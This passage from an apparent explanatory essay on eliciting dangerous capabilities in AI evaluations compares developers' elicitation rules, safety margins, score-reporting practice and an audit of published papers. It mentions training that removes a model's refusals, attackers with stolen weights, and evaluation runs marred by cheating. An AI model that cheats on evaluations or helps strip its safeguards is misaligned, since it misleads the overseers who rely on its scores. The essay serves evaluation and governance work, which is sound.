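| 1 | 1 | 3.0 | 4 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 1.0 | 3 | 1.0 |
| 5 | 1 | 0.6 | 1 | 2.4 |

The scores before training and after five examples aren't enough to tell these models apart. But the EDL per example falls steadily for the model that already had the skill and rises for the one that had to learn it. Donoway and colleagues report the same two patterns in experiments with real models on arithmetic and reasoning tasks.

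The measure covers only training on correct answers, not training by reward, and its results depend on how the evaluators train the model. Learning the answer format can also distort the pattern, because a model learns the format quickly even when it learns the skill slowly. Donoway and colleagues therefore recommend counting only the part of each response that contains the answer.

Donoway and colleagues also mention experiments in which they taught models a skill, such as multiplication, before training them on a task that needed it. This reduced the amount of information the models needed from the task by a factor of about 10 to 100, and the pattern changed from teaching to elicitation. The same examples can therefore teach a skill to one model and elicit it from another, so evaluators can't give a training set a single label for every model they test. The difference also affects the risk,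 because someone with few resources may be able to elicit a skill the model already has but not teach it a new one.

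## Rules on how hard to elicit and how to report the score

Before evaluators decide how much training, computing or software to give a model, they need to know whose resources to match. AI developers' safety rules usually name an actor, and that choice also determines much of what the test measures.

### Whose resources evaluators should match

In a safety framework, a developer sets out which capabilities it considers dangerous, how it will test for them, and what it will do if a model has them. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares 12 frameworks and finds commitments on elicitation in seven. The European Union has a similar rule in its Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which developers can sign to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act.

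The table compares five rules. Its sources are OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the clauses METR quotes from the other companies and from the Code, and a summary of the Code in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025).

| Rule | Whose resources to match | What evaluators may add |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | The adversary in the threat model | The strongest settings, the best available scaffolds, a version that hardly ever refuses, and fine-tuning if the weights will be public |
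| Microsoft | The actors in the threat model for each capability | Fine-tuning on the tested capability, better prompts, several agents working together, and whichever tools help most |
| Google DeepMind (2025 version) | Nobody in particular, but the systems people will probably build with the model | Scaffolds and other additions |
| Anthropic (2025 version, since replaced) | A realistic attacker, who may have bypassed the safeguards or stolen the model | Fine-tuning, scaffolds, expert prompts, and a version without safety training |
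| EU Code of Practice | People who might misuse the model, and its expected use | At least state-of-the-art methods, such as more computing, tools, scaffolds, prompts and fine-tuning |

Most accommodations are easy to recognise once a rule names an actor. Google DeepMind's evaluators have a harder job because they must predict what other people will build.

The rules differ most on fine-tuning. OpenAI gives the release of a model's weights as its example of when to fine-tune, while Anthropic's 2025 rule required at least basic fine-tuning, on the assumption that someone might steal the weights. Skipping fine-tuning because theft is unlikely would be somewhat circular, since OpenAI requires stronger security for models that reach its "High" threshold. A model that stayed below the threshold only because nobody had fine-tuned it would be easier to steal.

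The EU's rule combines two standards, using state-of-the-art methods and matching what the actor could do. These can conflict, since a lone novice doesn't have state-of-the-art methods. Evaluators could satisfy both by running the strongest test first and then a weaker one for each less capable actor. Microsoft's rule covers the opposite case, where the actor has more resources than the evaluators, and requires them to extrapolate from the resources they used to those the actor would have.

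Anthropic has moved away from detailed rules on testing. Its original 2023 policy had specific rules, such as using 1% of compute for elicitation. In October 2024, Anthropic replaced them with a general requirement to match the expected efforts of potential adversaries. The current version, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), has no elicitation rule, although Anthropic also publishes a separate compliance framework under California's frontier AI law.

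The policy's thresholds still describe actors in some detail. The threshold for known chemical and biological weapons concerns people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree. The one for new weapons concerns a team with millions of dollars and support from recent PhD graduates of top programmes. Evaluators could use these descriptions to decide what help to allow, but an outsider would find it hard to show that the evaluators had allowed too little.

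Some thresholds also specify what the actor would have without the model. OpenAI compares a novice who has the model with one who has only the tools available in 2021. If the comparison were always with last year's tools, each new model might add only a little, and nobody would notice how much the total had grown.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, published by SaferAI researchers in December 2025, scores 12 frameworks against standards from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The scores range from 8% to 34%, and every company scores below 25% on defining how much risk it will accept. The researchers criticise phrases such as "may consider" and "as appropriate", which make it hard to tell whether a company has kept its commitments. California can fine a developer up to $1 million for violating its own framework, which gives companies a reason to keep their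 promises vague. The scores measure what companies have written, so a company with a vague rule may still test thoroughly.

### One model and three actors

Suppose evaluators want to know whether a model can break into a company's network. They start with the publicly available service, including its safeguards, and connect it to a scaffold that anyone can download. They then add four changes, one at a time. The table gives invented success rates and classifies each change for three actors.

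| Change | Success rate after it | Lone user of the guarded service | Well-funded group with stolen weights | Developer's own staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2% | | | |
| Budget of 50 million tokens | 8% | Accommodation | Accommodation | Accommodation |
| Training that removes refusals | 40% | Modification | Accommodation | Accommodation |
| Fine-tuning on thousands of break-ins | 60% | Modification | Accommodation | Accommodation |
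| The developer's internal tools | 70% | Modification | Modification | Accommodation |

The evaluators might report the 60% that the fine-tuned model achieved with the large budget. That figure is far too high for the lone user, who can afford the tokens but can't retrain the model. The lone user's figure is 8%, or somewhat more if they keep rewording refused requests. If the developer started selling fine-tuning to its customers, some of the training would become an accommodation for them too. OpenAI lists enabling fine-tuning among the changes that can make an earlier assessment outdated.

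60% is about right for the group with stolen weights, if the group can rent enough chips to run the model and has people who know how to train it. The internal tools would count as an accommodation only if the group had stolen them too.

For the developer's staff, 60% is too low, because they may also have internal tools. Anthropic recommends that developers of AI able to automate top-tier research guard against insiders with "maximal levels of access", including the chief executive. It mentions internal tools with fewer restrictions than public products, and unauthorised changes to models. But most employees have less access. For someone who can use the internal tools but can't start a training run unnoticed, the fine-tuning would be a modification.

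Outside evaluators may be unable to run the test they need. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, report that these evaluators often have limited model access, information and time. A team that can use only the guarded service can't measure the 60%, even if it is worried about theft. The EU's Code calls for "appropriate" access, but Charnock and colleagues point out that it doesn't specify what that means in practice. A sensible minimum would be the access that the actor in the threat model would have.

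### Stronger attackers, skilled evaluators and safety margins

One objection to matching elicitation to today's actors is that it understates later risk, because people may use a model for years while scaffolds improve and computing gets cheaper. OpenAI accepts the objection and treats any single round of elicitation as a lower bound on what people may get from the model. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a newer document written to meet legal requirements, repeats the point and calls for "appropriate safety margins".

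A safety margin is the gap between the score at which a developer acts and the score it considers dangerous. Suppose a developer considers a 50% success rate dangerous and expects better scaffolds and tools to triple the odds of success every year. The odds would then rise ninefold in two years. A model that succeeds 10% of the time today has odds of 1/9, so in two years its odds would be 1, which is a 50% success rate. The developer should therefore strengthen its safeguards once the model reaches 10%.

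With a margin, the test still measures what today's actor can do, and the forecast is a separate number that others can dispute. If evaluators instead gave the model every advantage they could imagine a future attacker having, readers couldn't tell how much of the score was measured and how much was guessed.

Nobody knows how fast the odds will rise, which weakens this approach. Anthropic's original policy required a sixfold buffer, but the company dropped it in 2024 because the science of evaluation wasn't mature enough to support a precise figure. Developers now use looser margins. OpenAI has treated models as having crossed a threshold when it couldn't rule that out, even without direct evidence. In April 2026, Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* introduced "Tracked Capability Levels". According to the newsletter article *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, these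 trigger assessment and safeguards before a model reaches a critical level.

Developers can also retest. Anthropic's 2024 policy called for a new assessment after six months of improvements in fine-tuning and other elicitation methods, and its current one requires a risk report every three to six months. But retesting helps only if the developer can still restrict the model, so a model with public weights needs a larger margin from the start.

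The opposite objection is that maximal elicitation measures the evaluators' skill. If one team gets a 30% success rate from a model and another gets 60% by writing better scaffolds, the difference comes from the scaffolds rather than the model. A developer with excellent evaluators would also appear to have a more dangerous model than a rival with poor evaluators, and might have to pay for more safeguards. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026) similarly treats prompt formats, settings and the conditions in which a model runs as part of what evaluators measure.

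However, an attacker's skill also matters. When a score is meant to show what a skilled group could achieve with the model, the evaluators stand in for that group, so their skill distorts the score only if it differs from the group's. A team of expert hackers is a reasonable substitute for a state agency but a poor one for a novice. Evaluators can estimate their own contribution by attempting the task without the model.

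Maximal elicitation is also better at ruling out a capability than at confirming one. OpenAI notes that some evaluations can help show that a model has not reached a threshold, but that passing them doesn't prove it has. A team that elicits the capability with every advantage therefore has to repeat the test with only the resources of the actor in question. As models improve, fewer will fail the first test, so the repeat will matter more.

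Some thresholds include the help a model gets in their definition. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 2026) announced that the company's Astra model had met its "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity. OpenAI says Astra can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems "with the right tools and access". One of the two ways to meet this threshold concerns a "tool-augmented model", so testing Astra without tools would have been a modification. The rules may soon change, since OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) announced plans to revise the framework.

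### Marked scores on admissions tests

Evaluators who choose the right conditions still have to tell readers what they were. American admissions tests used to do this on score reports. When a student took the SAT with extra time, the report sent to colleges carried a mark, called a flag, showing that the conditions were nonstandard. Supporters of flags could point to evidence that students who had extra time later earned lower college grades than their scores predicted.

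Mark Breimhorst, who has no hands, took the GMAT, an admissions test for business schools, with extra time. Educational Testing Service (ETS), which ran the test, flagged his scores. In *Breimhorst v. ETS*, he argued that the flag revealed his disability and encouraged schools to distrust his results. ETS settled the case in 2001 and agreed to stop flagging extra time on the GMAT, the GRE and several other tests. The settlement didn't cover the SAT, which belongs to the College Board, but a majority of an expert panel then recommended ending the practice. In 2002 the College Board announced it would stop flagging SAT scores the following year.

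Because the case ended in a settlement, no court finally ruled on whether flags were legal. Researchers still disagreed about whether the scores were comparable. A major reason for ending flags was fairness to the people whose scores were flagged. A flag disclosed something an applicant might want to keep private, and some students may have gone without extra time to avoid a flag. Without flags, colleges could no longer tell which scores came from longer tests, even where the extra time had inflated them.

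This reason doesn't apply to a model, because a note on its score reveals a token budget or a set of tools rather than a medical condition, and the note won't lead the model to refuse a tool. Publishing the test conditions also benefits the people with the most at stake, those the model could harm if its score is misleading.

Anthropic allows itself to redact its public risk reports to comply with the law or to protect intellectual property, public safety or personal privacy. It promises to disclose that each redaction exists and to try to explain it briefly. Public safety is the strongest of these reasons, because a detailed account of how evaluators elicited a dangerous skill could help an attacker do the same. But a developer can usually report that it fine-tuned the model on 5,000 examples without publishing the examples.

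Readers would learn very little from a simple flag on an AI score anyway. The label "nonstandard" was informative on the SAT because the test had standard conditions. Most AI evaluations have no agreed standard, so a report has to describe the actual test conditions.

### What published studies leave out

Academic papers often omit these details. *Frontier Lag*, by Gringras and Salahshoor, audits 18,574 papers from January 2022 to April 2026 that evaluate language models. It measures how far the tested models were behind the best public model at the time on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined measure of ability on which GPT-5 scores 150. The median gap was 10.45 points, larger than the 7.9 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5, and it was growing by about 4 points a year.

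Only 18.4% of the papers with full text say when the testing took place, so Gringras and Salahshoor had to estimate many of the dates, which may exaggerate the gap. The median gap was only 3.52 points among 746 papers that gave a date and tested a model with an index score. That gap may also be smaller because researchers who record the date take more care to test a recent model.

The audit distinguishes between testing an old model, testing a weaker model when a stronger version was available (GPT-4o mini instead of GPT-4o, for example), and not reporting the settings. Using an old or weak model changes the test taker, so it is neither an accommodation nor a modification. When settings are unreported, readers can't tell what help the model had, which is the problem flags were meant to solve. Among papers on reasoning models, only 21.2% of full texts and 2.2% of abstracts disclosed whether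 reasoning mode was on.

Studies often draw conclusions much broader than their tests. Gringras and Salahshoor estimate that 52.5% of abstracts draw conclusions about "AI" in general instead of the models tested. In their hypothetical example, a study finds that GPT-4o mini, with no tools and no reasoning mode, is bad at diagnosing patients, and a newspaper reports that AI fails at clinical diagnosis.

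Small disadvantages can add up to a large one. If nine features of a test each preserve 90% of a model's performance and act independently, about 39% (0.9^9) remains. Gringras and Salahshoor acknowledge that independence is a simplification, because one feature can partly make up for the lack of another.

The audit doesn't show that any particular paper reached the wrong conclusion, because Gringras and Salahshoor didn't repeat the studies with better models. They also don't accuse researchers of bad faith. The papers they audited cover medicine, law, coding, education and scientific reasoning, not dangerous capabilities specifically. The same omissions would matter more in tests of dangerous capabilities.

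### What a score report should disclose

Gringras and Salahshoor propose a 13-item reporting checklist that they want journals to enforce and funders to make a condition of grants. Stanford HAI's *Validating Claims About AI*, a guide for policymakers, suggests three simpler questions about any score: what someone is claiming, what they tested, and what evidence connects the two. A report on the 60% in the earlier example might answer the first two as follows.

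| What to disclose | Example |
|---|---|
| Claim | What a well-funded group with stolen weights could do to a company network |
| Model and date | The exact version, tested in November 2026 |
| Extra training | Refusals removed, then fine-tuning on 5,000 break-ins, none of them in the test |
| Scaffold and tools | A named public scaffold with a command line and web search |
| Budget and attempts | 50 million tokens, one attempt per task, no feedback on success |
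| Scoring | Runs with cheating or software faults repeated after repairs |
| Results for comparison | 8% for the guarded service, and 5% for the same team without the model |
| Margin | Safeguards needed at 10%, assuming that the odds triple each year for two years |

Several of these entries let readers adjust the score for their own purposes. Someone worried about ordinary users can use the 8% figure, while someone who expects slower progress in scaffolds can recalculate the margin. Evaluators could also replace the single 60% figure with a curve showing the score at every budget.

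The third question needs evidence beyond a list of conditions, such as a reason to believe that a model which broke into an undefended test network could also break into a company watching for intruders.
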